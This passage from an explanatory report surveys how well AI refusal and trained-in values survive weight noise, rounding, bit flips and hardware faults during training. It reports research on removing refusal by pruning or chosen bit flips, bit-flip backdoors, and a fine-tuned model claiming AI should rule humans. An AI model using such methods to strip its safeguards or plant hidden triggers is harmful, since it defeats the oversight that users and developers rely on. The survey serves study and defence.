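Refusal can depend on a single direction in the activations and still survive random noise well. A great many weights contribute to the activation along any one direction, so a mechanism that is narrow in the activations need not be narrow in the weights. Random errors also have only a small component along that direction, for the same reason that random weight errors largely cancel. With 4,096 activations, typically only 1/64 of a random error's length lies along a given direction.

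### The first words of a reply

Refusal is also concentrated at the start of a reply. According to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), safety training mainly changes a model's predictions for the first few tokens. A model without safety training is about as safe as a trained one if its replies start with a simple refusal phrase, and a trained model often complies if its reply begins some other way. Kaya's test of replies that had already begun to comply probes this weakness.

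*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers an explanation. Developers train models on complete refusals, but once a reply has opened with "I cannot", the rest is easy to predict, so the model learns little from it. Training with the standard loss raises the right token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave that token. This factor is 0.95 if the first token of a refusal has a probability of 0.05, but only 0.01 for a later token with a probability of 0.99.

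A refusal therefore depends on the margins of its first few tokens, whereas a working program depends on hundreds of margins. That may be one reason programming had a narrower basin than refusal in two of the models that Chen and colleagues tested with weight noise. But an error in one of those first few tokens can change the whole reply.

Developers can change which part of a model's output determines how it handles a request. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes models that assess a request and write down a decision before they answer. In these models, the effect of safety training extends over the whole assessment and peaks near the decision. It no longer depends on an opening phrase, but a short stretch of text still determines the outcome.

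### A small share of the weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched two Llama-2 chat models for weights that matter for refusing but not for general ability. About 3% of the weights fit this description. With them removed, the models went from refusing every harmful request to failing to refuse over 90% of them, with little loss of other abilities.

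Karamat and Chamon (2026), in *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, reduced the share further, setting 0.19% of the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat to zero. The model then failed to refuse 53 of 100 harmful requests, while its score on a set of general benchmarks fell only from 52.2% to 51.6%. They counted any reply without a typical refusal phrase as a failure, and had not yet compared the result with zeroing the same number of randomly chosen weights.

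They also point out that 0.19% of this model is still about 13 million weights. Destroying a random 0.19% of the whole model would hit only about 25,000 of them. The concentration therefore matters very little when faults are random, though it would matter a great deal to someone who knew where the weights were.

It may also be avoidable. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) proposes removing the weights that matter most for safety a few at a time and retraining the model after each removal, so that refusal depends on more of the network.

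### Evidence that refusal has several sources

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) separated 11 kinds of refusal in three chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights. These ranged from refusals concerning crime or hate speech to ones unrelated to harm, such as declining a request that lacked necessary information. Each kind had its own direction. In one of the models, Gemma-2-9B, the similarity between two directions was usually 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

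In that model, removing the direction for any one kind undid at most 14% of the refusals in a mixed test, while removing a direction estimated from all 11 kinds together undid 81%. Joad and colleagues conclude that the kinds share a core and each adds something of its own. But the results varied between models. In Qwen-7B, removing either of two single-kind directions undid more than half of the refusals.

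Other work weakens the single-direction account more directly. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports several directions in a small Gemma model that each affect refusal and barely affect one another. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found no single direction that controls refusal in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The best candidate undid 4% of refusals, and another undid 88% but only by making the text incoherent. GPT-OSS writes out its reasoning before it answers, so refusal may be determined at more than one point.

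Which weights are identified as the small share responsible for safety also depends on the harmful requests used to find them. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, applied four published methods for finding a model's "safety region", using ten sets of harmful requests for each. They could not reproduce one of the methods. For the other three, they divided the number of components (weights or groups of weights) in all ten regions by the number in at least one. The result was between 0.28 and 0.72 in most cases. After they excluded components that also mattered for general ability, it fell to between 0.14 and 0.37 for two of the methods and lower still for the third.

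Li and colleagues read this as a failure to find a stable region. But ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have almost nothing in common, so even an overlap of 0.14 seems to indicate a stable core, with the rest of the selection depending on the test questions. Some of that core probably also serves general ability. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) found that the parts of the weights with the strongest effect on safety also strongly affected usefulness.

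The premise that values are spread through the weights is therefore partly right for refusal. Many weights contribute to refusal, but in many models their combined effect is concentrated in a few activations and a few tokens.

### Refusal as a stand-in for values

A model that no longer refuses harmful requests may still recognize that they are harmful. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found separate directions for recognizing that a request is harmful and for refusing it. Some models still represented a request as harmful while they complied with it. Damage to refusal could therefore leave much of the underlying knowledge in place. A damaged model might also keep refusing requests after its ability to judge them has deteriorated.

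Refusal is also an unusually simple behaviour. It is a yes-or-no choice near the start of a reply, marked by recognizable phrases. A test of refusal doesn't directly measure honesty or an AI agent's willingness to report its own mistakes. Neither has such a marker, and the second might only show after hours of work.

Few experiments have disturbed a model's weights and measured a trained-in preference other than refusal. Masud and Shefa (2026) tested a preference for pandas in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*. They trained one group of copies of Qwen2.5-7B on number sequences written by a model instructed to love pandas, a second group on text that states the preference openly, and a control group on sequences from a neutral model. The first group picked up the preference even though its sequences never mention pandas, an effect known as subliminal learning. Masud and Shefa then rounded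 the weights of all the copies with two 4-bit methods, HQQ and NF4, whose errors differed in size by less than 4%. The table shows how likely each group was to name the panda as its favourite animal, averaged over two training runs.

| Training | 16-bit | 4-bit, HQQ | 4-bit, NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number sequences from the panda-loving model | 54% | 64% | 29% |
| Text that states the preference | 51% | 51% | 52% |
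| Neutral number sequences | 17% | 17% | 18% |

The openly trained preference hardly changed, while the hidden one either grew by about a quarter or lost about 70% of its strength, measured against the control group. Masud and Shefa also shuffled the HQQ errors among neighbouring weights, much as Kaya did. The hidden preference then ranged from 0.2 to 1.6 times its original strength, but never became an aversion. Developers train most values openly, so the result for the openly trained preference may be more relevant, but it comes from one harmless preference in one model.

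### Why late training may be fragile

A model first learns language and facts from a huge body of text, and developers usually train its values afterwards, in much smaller steps. According to *DAQ* (2026), behaviour from this late training often depends on small changes to the weights, which later rounding can suppress. Rounding can also interfere during the training itself.

*AuroraRL* (2026) reports that most weights in Qwen3-8B were between 0.001 and 0.1, and that most single training steps changed a weight by between 0.0000001 and 0.000001. For the weight of 0.015625 used earlier, the next larger number that BF16 can store is 0.015747, a gap of 0.000122. A step of 0.000001 is far less than half that gap, so if the computer rounds each result to the nearest BF16 value, the weight stays at 0.015625 even after a million such steps in the same direction.

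The usual remedy is to keep a second, 32-bit copy of the weights during training. Small updates then add up, and after 62 of them the BF16 version of this weight moves to its next value. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) confirms that updates too small to change a BF16 weight eventually take effect with a 32-bit copy but are permanently lost without one. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) gives the rule that BF16 loses any update smaller than 1/512 of the weight. An update of 0.00001 therefore cannot change any weight above about 0.004. In the part of a robot-control model that chooses actions, 88% of the weights were above that size.

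The number of weights that change in late training also depends on the type of training. According to *The Path Not Taken* (2025), reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, left 36 to 92% of the BF16 weights unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, typically left only 0.6 to 18.8% unchanged. Even when 92% of the weights stay the same, 560 million change in a model with 7 billion.

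### Forgotten text that came back

The best-known sign of this fragility comes from unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget something, such as private data or a copyrighted book. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested six unlearning methods on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels, then rounded the weights. The methods that also protected the model's other abilities left it with an average of 21% of the knowledge it was supposed to forget, and rounding the weights to 4 bits raised that to 83%.

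The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 100, how closely models reproduced passages from the novels. Two of the methods run ordinary training in reverse on the novels, and the other two train the model to treat the novels' text as a bad answer. As a safeguard, each method either continues normal training on other text or keeps the model's predictions on that text close to the original model's.

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
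|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Reversed training, normal training on other text | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Reversed training, predictions kept close | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Bad-answer training, normal training on other text | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Bad-answer training, predictions kept close | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | not given | 13.6 |

The last row is an important control. Rounding did not put the novels' text into a model that was never trained on them, so the text must already have been in the other models' weights before rounding.

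Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to how little unlearning changes the weights. Unlearning uses tiny updates to protect the model's other abilities, so most weights stay close to their original values. If the 4-bit grid has a spacing of 0.01 and unlearning lowers a weight from 0.018 to 0.017, both values round to 0.02 and the change disappears. An 8-bit grid is much finer, so it preserves more of these changes.

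But rounding does not erase small changes on average. A weight that falls from 0.0155 to 0.0145 goes from 0.02 to 0.01 after rounding, which makes the change ten times larger. If the weights lie evenly between the grid points, a shift of 0.001 carries one in ten of them across a boundary, and each of those moves by 0.01. The average change after rounding is then

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

which is the same as before. The chance element also matters little when many weights are involved. For n weights that each shift by δ on a grid with step Δ, the total change is about √(nδ/Δ) times as large as its random variation. With a million weights and the numbers above, that factor is 316.

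This argument led Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, to look for another cause, which they found in the training software. The program that Zhang and colleagues used kept its weights in BF16 with no 32-bit copy, so 83% of the weights never moved. The changes were concentrated in weights below about 0.004 in magnitude, where BF16 has finer steps. On a grid with a step of 0.01, everything between −0.005 and 0.005 rounds to zero. Because those weights are not spread evenly across the rounding boundaries, the averaging fails.

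To test this, Yuan and Yuan changed only the rounding inside the training program. Their version rounds up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely. An update of 0.000001 to the example weight then has a 0.8% chance of moving it to the next value the format can store, so the average change equals the intended update. After ten passes over the news articles, the models were rounded to 4 bits. Those trained with the original rounding scored 30.2 for reproducing the articles, and those trained with random rounding scored 0.09.

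That comparison makes the new method look better than it is, because its models had forgotten too much before any rounding. In a fairer test, Yuan and Yuan stopped training both versions earlier. Rounding then restored 24.9 points with the old method and 2.1 with the new one. One coarse type of 4-bit rounding still restored some of the text with either method. The failure that Zhang and colleagues discovered is real, but much of it seems to come from how the models were trained, and 4-bit rounding does not necessarily reverse late training.

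As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues took larger steps in selected parts of the network. With reversed training and predictions kept close, this reduced the 4-bit score on the novels from 75.6 to 16.4. The model's score on related knowledge it was supposed to keep also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5.

Erasure can't fully explain changes in values, either. If rounding just undid safety training, rounded models would always refuse less, but Kaya's 4-bit Llama refused more. In the panda experiment, both rounding methods kept over 99% of the weight change that created the preference, yet one removed most of its effect. A value can apparently remain in the weights but lose much of its influence on behaviour, because rounding also disturbs the rest of the network.

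### The worry about a flipped sign

Losing a value is different from acquiring the opposite one. In the Arbital article *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a very capable AI that contains an explicit formula, V, for everything humans value and chooses its actions to make V as high as possible. In this example, if something such as a cosmic ray introduced a minus sign, the AI would make V as low as possible instead. Because V describes the worst outcomes as exactly as the best ones, the result could be worse than human extinction.

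The entry considers a patch in which the AI pursues

U = V + W

where W is a huge penalty for something pointless, such as a piece of paper with a particular string of characters on it. If the sign of U flips, the AI fills the universe with that paper and ignores the things people dread. Yudkowsky says the patch would fail, because the AI could see that W serves no purpose of its own and would leave it out of any successor it built. People who discussed the idea online in 2020 noticed another gap. If the error reverses V alone, the AI pursues −V + W and the penalty gives no protection.

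Another proposal in those discussions was to multiply a formula U, which runs from 0 to 1, by a trivial fact X that the AI can set to either 1 or −1. An AI that maximizes XU makes both U and X equal to 1. If the sign is reversed, it still makes U equal to 1 but sets X to −1. This protects against a sign flip of the whole product, but not against an error inside U.

Yudkowsky preferred not to give an early AI a complete description of human values. An AI with a limited task and a rule against side effects its operators had not approved would not contain the information needed to find the worst outcomes. One reader of the entry doubted that an AI that learns what people want could lack this information, since learning what they value also reveals what they hate.

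Most of the replies in 2020 were about how likely such an error was. Some participants expected testing to catch an error this glaring before anyone deployed the system, and pointed out that error-correcting memory already guards against single bit flips. Others answered that every safeguard fails sometimes, and that a person changing a setting in a running system was a more likely cause than a cosmic ray. Another argument was that most sign errors would break an AI without reversing its aims. For example, an AI with a reversed reward for exploring would stop learning. If an AI handled its final goals and intermediate steps in the same way, a general flip would make it avoid good plans as well as good outcomes, leaving it ineffective.

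### The GPT-2 incident

One real case shows that a reversed goal need not make a system ineffective. Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI described it in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They were training GPT-2, an early language model, to write text that people rated highly. The training maximized

r − βK

where r is the predicted human rating, K measures how far the model has drifted from normal language, and β sets the strength of that penalty.

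A change to the program introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the rating. The bug flipped the sign of the penalty twice, which left it unchanged, so the model in effect maximized −r − βK. It wrote fluent text that people would rate as badly as possible. If the penalty had been reversed too, the model would also have gained from drifting away from normal language and would probably have produced nonsense. The human raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only when it had finished.

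The sign error was in the training code, and the stored weights worked as intended throughout. The model learned its bad behaviour through a long series of updates that all pushed the wrong way. The incident is therefore good evidence that training towards a reversed goal can produce a competent model with bad aims, but not that disturbing finished weights can do the same.

### Explicit goals and learned ones

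In a program with an explicit goal, flipping a single bit could reverse that goal. Suppose an AI scores each possible action, multiplies the score by a stored number c and takes the action with the highest result. If c is 1, flipping its sign bit gives −1, and the AI takes the lowest-scoring action every time. But in a system with 1.1 trillion bits, the size of a 70-billion-weight model in BF16, a random flip has only a one in 1.1 trillion chance of hitting that bit.

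Nobody has found a weight in a language model that holds the sign of a goal in this way. The preference for refusing over complying comes from sums of many products of weights and activations. Call such a sum d. If random damage reverses the sign of a fraction f of its terms, the average result is

(1 − 2f) × d

Reversing a tenth of the terms leaves 80% of the preference, and reversing half of them leaves nothing on average. A full reversal requires nearly all of the terms to change sign together. Random damage should therefore weaken a learned preference long before it could reverse it. This averaging doesn't apply to the few weights with an outsized effect, but when Galil and colleagues flipped the signs of targeted weights, they destroyed an ability and did not invert a goal.

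Refusal has no obvious opposite. Arditi and colleagues made models do what users asked, harmful or not, by removing the refusal direction, and made them decline everything by strengthening it, but neither change made a model seek out harm.

A model's values are more vulnerable to bit flips during training than afterward, because the training program contains single numbers, such as the factor that scales the reward, whose sign decides what the model learns. An unnoticed flip of such a sign could have the same effect as the GPT-2 bug.

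### A small change that shifts character

Work on emergent misalignment is the strongest challenge to this reassuring view. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then praised dictators, gave dangerous advice and said that AI should rule over humans. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were of this kind, compared with none of the original model's. The effect almost vanished when the examples made clear that the user wanted insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class.

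The change to the weights can be very simple. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect in a 14-billion-weight model with a rank-1 change. This is a change to a table of weights in which the weight in row i and column j moves by

Δwᵢⱼ = bᵢ × aⱼ

For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, 8,192 numbers determine the change to all 16.8 million weights.

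So a network's character can change broadly without a sign bit flipping. A likely reason is that a model learns from its training text to imitate many sorts of people, including malicious ones, and a small change can make one of them more prominent. The terms of the sum do not have to reverse one by one if the network already has the mechanisms for the other behaviour. But even here most answers to the test questions stayed acceptable, so the network's character shifted broadly without cleanly reversing.

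A harmful direction can exist without random damage being likely to follow it. A rank-1 change moves every weight by a coordinated amount, whereas random noise on the same table typically has only 1/4,096 of its length along any given direction, and is as likely to point away from the harmful behaviour as towards it. To push the model equally far, the noise would have to be about 4,096 times as long as the trained change. If the trained change were 0.1% as long as the table's own weights, the noise would be about four times as long as those weights, and the model would produce nonsense. Even with a thousand separate harmful directions, the noise's largest share along any of them would be only about three times the typical share, so the result would be much the same.

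The gap between random and chosen changes is just as large for bit flips. Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024) found in *PRISONBREAK* that 5 to 25 chosen bit flips could remove refusal in ten open models while leaving their other abilities largely intact. In a BF16 model with 7 billion weights, five random flips have about a one in 10^53 chance of hitting a particular set of five bits. Many other sets might do the same damage, but nobody has counted them, so the overall chance is unknown.

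## How often damage goes unnoticed

Random damage is very unlikely to give a model new aims, but it can make some of its answers worse without anyone noticing. A bit flip may leave the replies as good as before, even if some of the wording changes. It may cause a visible failure, such as a crash, an infinite or NaN result, or gibberish. Or it may cause a silent failure, in which the text looks normal but some answers are wrong or break rules that the model used to follow. One flip can have different outcomes for different prompts, so researchers usually count outcomes by reply or by program run.

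### Measured shares

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped random bits in a GPU's registers, the small stores that hold numbers during a calculation. They tested six models from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 124 million to 3.2 billion weights, on tasks ranging from completing a passage to summarizing news. A single flip crashed the program or changed at least one output token in 21.7% of runs on average. Eight flips did so in 85.6%. The flips seem to have acted independently, since eight independent flips would affect 1 − 0.783⁸, or 85.9%, of runs.

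The chance that a flip crashed the program depended little on which bit it hit, and was between 10 and 33% at most positions. The chance of a silent change to the output depended much more on the bit. For flips of the top exponent bit, it was 23% in GPT-2 and 24% in Llama 3.2, compared with about 1% or less for flips in low and middle bits.

Crashes were common because registers also hold memory addresses, and a wrong address can make the program try to access memory it isn't allowed to use. Programs don't use stored weights as addresses, so flips in weights should cause far fewer of these crashes.

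Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, separated harmless changes from harmful ones. They flipped bits in the numbers that attention saves for a system prompt. When many users share a system prompt, the serving software computes these numbers once and reuses them for every request. The saved numbers are activations, but a flip in them persists much as a flip in a weight does, until the software discards them.

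The model was Qwen3-8B in BF16. Yamamoto and Matsuura picked 30 of the saved numbers at random and flipped the top mantissa bit of each in turn, which changes a number by 25% to 50%. The table covers only requests the model had handled correctly before the flip.

| Task | Reply unchanged | Changed but still right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short Python programs | 87% | 13% | 0.3% |
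| Trivia questions | 99.5% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Multiple-choice exam (MMLU-Pro) | 36% | 60% | 3.8% |

Flipping the sign bit gave nearly the same results. Flipping the top exponent bit produced gibberish for two of the three numbers tested.

Only 2% of the changed programs stopped working, probably because there are many correct ways to write a program. Trivia answers rarely changed, but 59% of the changes made them wrong. That figure is somewhat too high, because the automatic scoring rejected answers such as "Tamar River" when the expected answer was "Tamar". When Yamamoto and Matsuura read the answers themselves, the figure was 47%.

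The wrong answers looked like ordinary mistakes because they occurred on questions where an operator would already expect the model to be unreliable. Yamamoto and Matsuura had the undamaged model answer each question 16 times with random sampling. It sometimes got the question wrong in 11% of the trivia cases, and these cases included all 204 of the harmful changes.

Outputs also change without any fault. When the software grouped requests differently, 11% of the programs changed, though none stopped working, and 1.5% of the multiple-choice answers became wrong. An operator who sees a reply change therefore cannot conclude that a bit has flipped.

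In one test, the system prompt told the model to decline requests for medical advice, and Yamamoto and Matsuura checked 89 such requests under each of the 30 flips. In 12 of these 2,670 cases, the reply began with the required refusal but then made a medical claim, for example by linking a stiff neck to the user's pillow. All 12 involved the same two requests, so the rate is uncertain. But a test based on refusal phrases, like those used in several of the studies described earlier, would have counted all 12 replies as refusals.

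Few comparable figures exist for how often damage to stored weights goes unnoticed. Liu and Chen's random-flip trials report only visible failures, with a collapse rate of up to 5.2%. Some of the other trials may have included silent failures, which a perplexity threshold of 100 would miss. Huang and colleagues measured average accuracy, which combines visible and silent failures. They also noticed that a damaged DeepSeek model sometimes switched from English to Chinese. A user would spot this at once, but it lowers the accuracy score only if the answer is also wrong.

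### Why the shares cannot be pooled

These studies can't be meaningfully averaged into one rate of silent failure because they count different things. Chai and colleagues count any changed token as silent data corruption, even if the new text is just as good or is obvious nonsense. By that definition, 64% of the multiple-choice replies in Yamamoto and Matsuura's test were silently corrupted. If only wrong answers count, the share is 3.8%. Almost half of those wrong replies also lacked the closing tag that the prompt required, so a simple format check would catch them. Excluding them leaves about 2%.

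The faults differ as well. Chai and colleagues flipped up to eight bits in a run, in registers that hold a number only briefly, while Liu and Chen flipped about 200,000 bits in the stored weights of OPT-125M.

How often damage shows also depends on the questions asked. Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, found that bit flips did more harm on tasks that needed more complex reasoning. But in Chai and colleagues' tests, maths word problems were among the more robust tasks, and some models still answered correctly in 40 to 50% of runs after eight flips. The results may conflict because Chai and colleagues chose problems that the undamaged model reliably solved, and Yamamoto and Matsuura's results suggest that flips rarely harm performance on those.

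A test can also be too hard to show damage. Huang and colleagues found that bit flips barely changed scores in languages where the models already scored close to chance. Sun and colleagues warn more generally that accuracy can make a language model look resilient to random flips when it isn't.

### One answer to most of the questions

Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, show how a flip can change a model's behaviour substantially while barely affecting its accuracy. They used five published methods for finding damaging bits to pick 64 candidates per method in each of three language models with 8-bit weights. They then flipped the candidates one at a time and asked the model 1,140 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The table combines the results for the five methods, for a total of 320 flips per model. The accuracy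 drops are relative, so a fall from 50% to 45% is a drop of a tenth.

| Model | Accuracy before | Flips with a drop under a tenth | A tenth to a half | A half or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.1% | 235 | 83 | 2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 54.4% | 315 | 2 | 3 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.1% | 197 | 3 | 120 |

Of the 960 flips, 747 (78%) reduced accuracy by less than a tenth, even though all of them were candidates from a search for damaging bits. Such searches normally look for sets of bits to flip together, so many of the bits they find may have little effect when flipped alone.

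Many of the flips in the middle column for Llama-2-7B broke the model completely, although their accuracy drops look moderate. Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, which for this model is a drop of only 47%. One search method found 63 of the 83 flips in that column, and 61 of the 64 flips it picked raised the model's perplexity from about 8 to over 1,000. With most of them, at least 90% of the model's answers were not one of the four letters. The accuracy test apparently compared only the model's scores for those letters, so it did not detect a failure that any user would have noticed.

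Another method found flips with the opposite pattern. Of its 64 flips, 18 made Llama-2-7B give the same answer, usually "A", to more than half of the questions. Only four flips reduced accuracy by a tenth or more, so at least 14 of those 18 did not reduce it that much.

The drop in accuracy did not reveal the model's shift toward answering "A", because accuracy measures only the share of right answers, not how the wrong ones are distributed. Suppose that the right answers are spread evenly over the four letters and a model answers "A" to 55% of the questions. It can still be right on the 25% where "A" is correct and on all of the 45% where it gives another letter, for a total of 70%. Llama-2-7B scored only 47% to begin with, so many of its answers could change from one wrong letter to another without lowering its score. The shift also raised the score on questions where "A" was correct, which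 offset some of the losses.

How far the answers shifted depends on how often the undamaged model gave each letter. It probably gave no letter more than half the time, because every letter stayed below half under all 64 flips from a third method, none of which reduced its accuracy by as much as a tenth. But if the undamaged model already answered "A" close to half the time, some of the 14 flips may have changed its answers little.

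Conversely, at least 31 flips in Mistral-7B cut accuracy by half or more without making any one answer dominate.

### What chosen flips can hide

A flip that makes a model answer "A" too often is easy to detect by counting how often the model gives each answer. A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a network give a particular output whenever the input contains a certain trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a picture. It is much harder to find because the network works almost exactly as before on all other inputs.

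Security researchers usually plant backdoors by tampering with the training data. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) instead planted them in image classifiers by flipping a single bit, in an attack called ONEFLIP, as Yamamoto and Matsuura note in their survey of earlier attacks. Changing one weight can therefore give an outsider control over some of a classifier's outputs while leaving its ordinary accuracy almost untouched. A larger accuracy test would not help, because ordinary test images don't contain the trigger that activates the backdoor. The result does not show that one flip is enough for a language model.

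Two studies extend this to language models. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (*TFL*, 2026) used fewer than 50 flips to make models give chosen wrong answers to selected questions, with little effect on unrelated ones. Lin, Zheng and colleagues (*Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, 2026) used flips to make mixture-of-experts models write much longer outputs with largely the same meaning, which raises the bill for customers who pay by the token.

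All of these results, like the removal of refusal with 5 to 25 flips described earlier, depend on someone choosing the bits, whereas random faults are untargeted. In Yamamoto and Matsuura's test, which flipped bits in randomly chosen numbers, mantissa and sign flips turned at most 5.8% of the correct replies on any task into wrong ones, mostly on questions that were already difficult for the model. Flips of the top exponent bit could do far more damage, but the resulting gibberish was easy to notice. A random flip could in principle plant a backdoor, but its trigger would also be arbitrary, and nobody would know what it was.

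When damage from cosmic rays or worn chips goes unnoticed, it typically causes a small number of extra mistakes. A saboteur could instead produce a model that passes every ordinary test and fails on one chosen question.

### Errors during training

A calculation error during training can end up in the model's weights. Such errors occur mostly because of defective chips. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions to silent data corruption in 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs. That is roughly one per 400 years of GPU operation. Google estimated one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models. Both figures exclude any corruption that nobody noticed.

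Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because they silently produced wrong results. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both, with the same data in the same order. Healthy machines always gave identical results for the same calculation, so any difference within a pair came from the faulty hardware.

On the worst machine, almost 3% of the numbers output by the attention layers were wrong, while several other machines made no errors in those layers. The errors came in bursts, and some numbers were wrong by a factor of a hundred or more. Their effect on the gradient was still small. In the worst case, the norm of the gradient error was 5.1% of the norm of the correct gradient.

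When Ma and colleagues trained models from scratch, the loss on every faulty machine was almost identical to that on its healthy partner, but the weights drifted steadily apart. One faulty machine's weights matched its partner's exactly for 450 steps, then diverged quickly after the first error. The drift was about equally fast on most machines, although some made far more errors than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that the errors mainly push training onto a different path, and that the training process then increases the difference.

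Training can take a different path without producing a worse model. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on six sets of multiple-choice questions, and most of the models from faulty machines were about as accurate as those from healthy ones. They disagreed with the healthy machine's model on no more questions than a model trained on the same data in a different order did, so by this measure most of the hardware errors had no more effect than ordinary variation in training.

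The one clear exception was a set of questions on which the loss spiked on several of the faulty machines. Training recovered when the spike came in the middle of the run, but in one case it came near the end, and the finished model got every test question wrong. Any quality check would catch that model, but a machine can make errors for a long time before they show up in the loss, if they ever do.

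In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) deliberately flipped bits on healthy hardware during matrix multiplication, which takes up much of the training time. They tested models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights. In the smallest model, the weights changed in every run, but only flips in exponent bits raised the loss measurably. Faults did much more harm in the gradient calculation than in the calculation of the model's predictions, because training uses the gradient directly to update the weights.

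The frequency of the faults made a large difference. Altenbernd and colleagues repeated one of the most harmful faults at different rates in 1,000-step runs with the smallest model. The normal loss was 4.30.

| Steps with a fault | Final loss |
|---|---|
| Every step | 7.38 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |

At the lowest fault rate, faults were no longer visible in the loss. Real faults are even rarer, so Altenbernd and colleagues describe their experiments as stress tests.

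In a longer stress test of 10,000 steps, all three models had a fault about once every 100 steps, and each fault lasted one to five steps. The faults raised the final loss by 0.08 to 0.12, and therefore the perplexity by 8 to 13%. The damaged models were about as good as undamaged ones had been 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier. A developer without a fault-free run for comparison might conclude that the model was learning slowly.

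A common safeguard can even turn a visible failure into a silent one. To prevent sudden jumps, developers limit the length of the gradient. If its length G exceeds a limit τ, the program multiplies the whole gradient by

τ/G

If a fault makes G infinite, this factor becomes zero, and so does the entire gradient. The program keeps running, but it moves the weights only by the momentum left over from earlier steps and learns nothing from the current data. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that one faulty chip could waste a step for thousands of chips sharing the work, though they tested only a single GPU. Without the limit, the same type of fault stopped the model from learning altogether, which is easier to notice.

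### Catching an error before training ends

The most direct remedy is to repeat suspicious steps. Altenbernd and colleagues recomputed the latest step whenever the size of the weight updates suddenly jumped. In the stress test, this brought the loss back to normal for all three models and added about 1% to the training time. However, they switched the faults off while repeating a step, and a broken chip might keep producing them.

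Small errors are harder to catch. *TrainSDC* (2026) tested a detector on faults injected while models computed their predictions during training. It caught 71% of them in Llama 3.2-1B and 63% in Qwen3-0.6B, with one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps. It caught 86% and 78% of the faults that corrupted 100,000 numbers at once, but only 43% and 41% of those that corrupted ten. Many of the missed errors may have been harmless, but any effect they had on the weights remained.

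A reference copy cannot help with these errors if the developer makes it after training. Let w be a weight as training without faults would have left it, and e the change caused by a hardware error. The finished model contains w + e, and so does the copy. Comparing the two gives

(w + e) − (w + e) = 0

so the check finds nothing wrong. If a later bit flip damages the weight, the operator can restore it from the copy, but only to w + e. The copy protects the model exactly as it was at the end of training, including its mistakes.

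Further training might remove some of the error, but only to the extent that the error raises the training loss. An error that weakened refusal in rare situations, for example, would hardly affect the loss, so training would do little to correct it. Neither Ma and colleagues nor Altenbernd and colleagues measured refusal or any other trained-in value, so it is unknown how often this happens.

Developers also save copies of the model during training, and a copy from before the error would be free of it. To use that copy, they have to know when the error occurred and repeat all the training since the copy was saved. A spike in the loss doesn't reliably show when the error occurred, because the hardware may have been corrupting the training for an unknown period before the spike, as Ma and colleagues observe.

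## Checking the stored weights

Once training has finished, a model's weights should stay the same until someone retrains or rounds them. An operator can therefore look for damage by checking that the stored bits have not changed, without knowing what any weight does. Other checks examine the numbers that the model computes while it runs. Many of these checks can miss arithmetic errors made with correct weights, damage to the checks themselves or the data they rely on, and flips that leave a weight at a normal size, such as the one that turned 0.0156 into 0.25.

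### Parity and error-correcting codes

The simplest check is a parity bit. The memory stores one extra bit with each group of bits and sets it so that the total number of 1s is even. The weight 0.015625, or 0 01111001 0000000 in binary, has five 1s, so its parity bit is 1. If one bit flips, the total becomes odd. Parity can't show which bit flipped, and it misses any even number of flips. One parity bit per 16-bit weight adds 6.25% to the storage.

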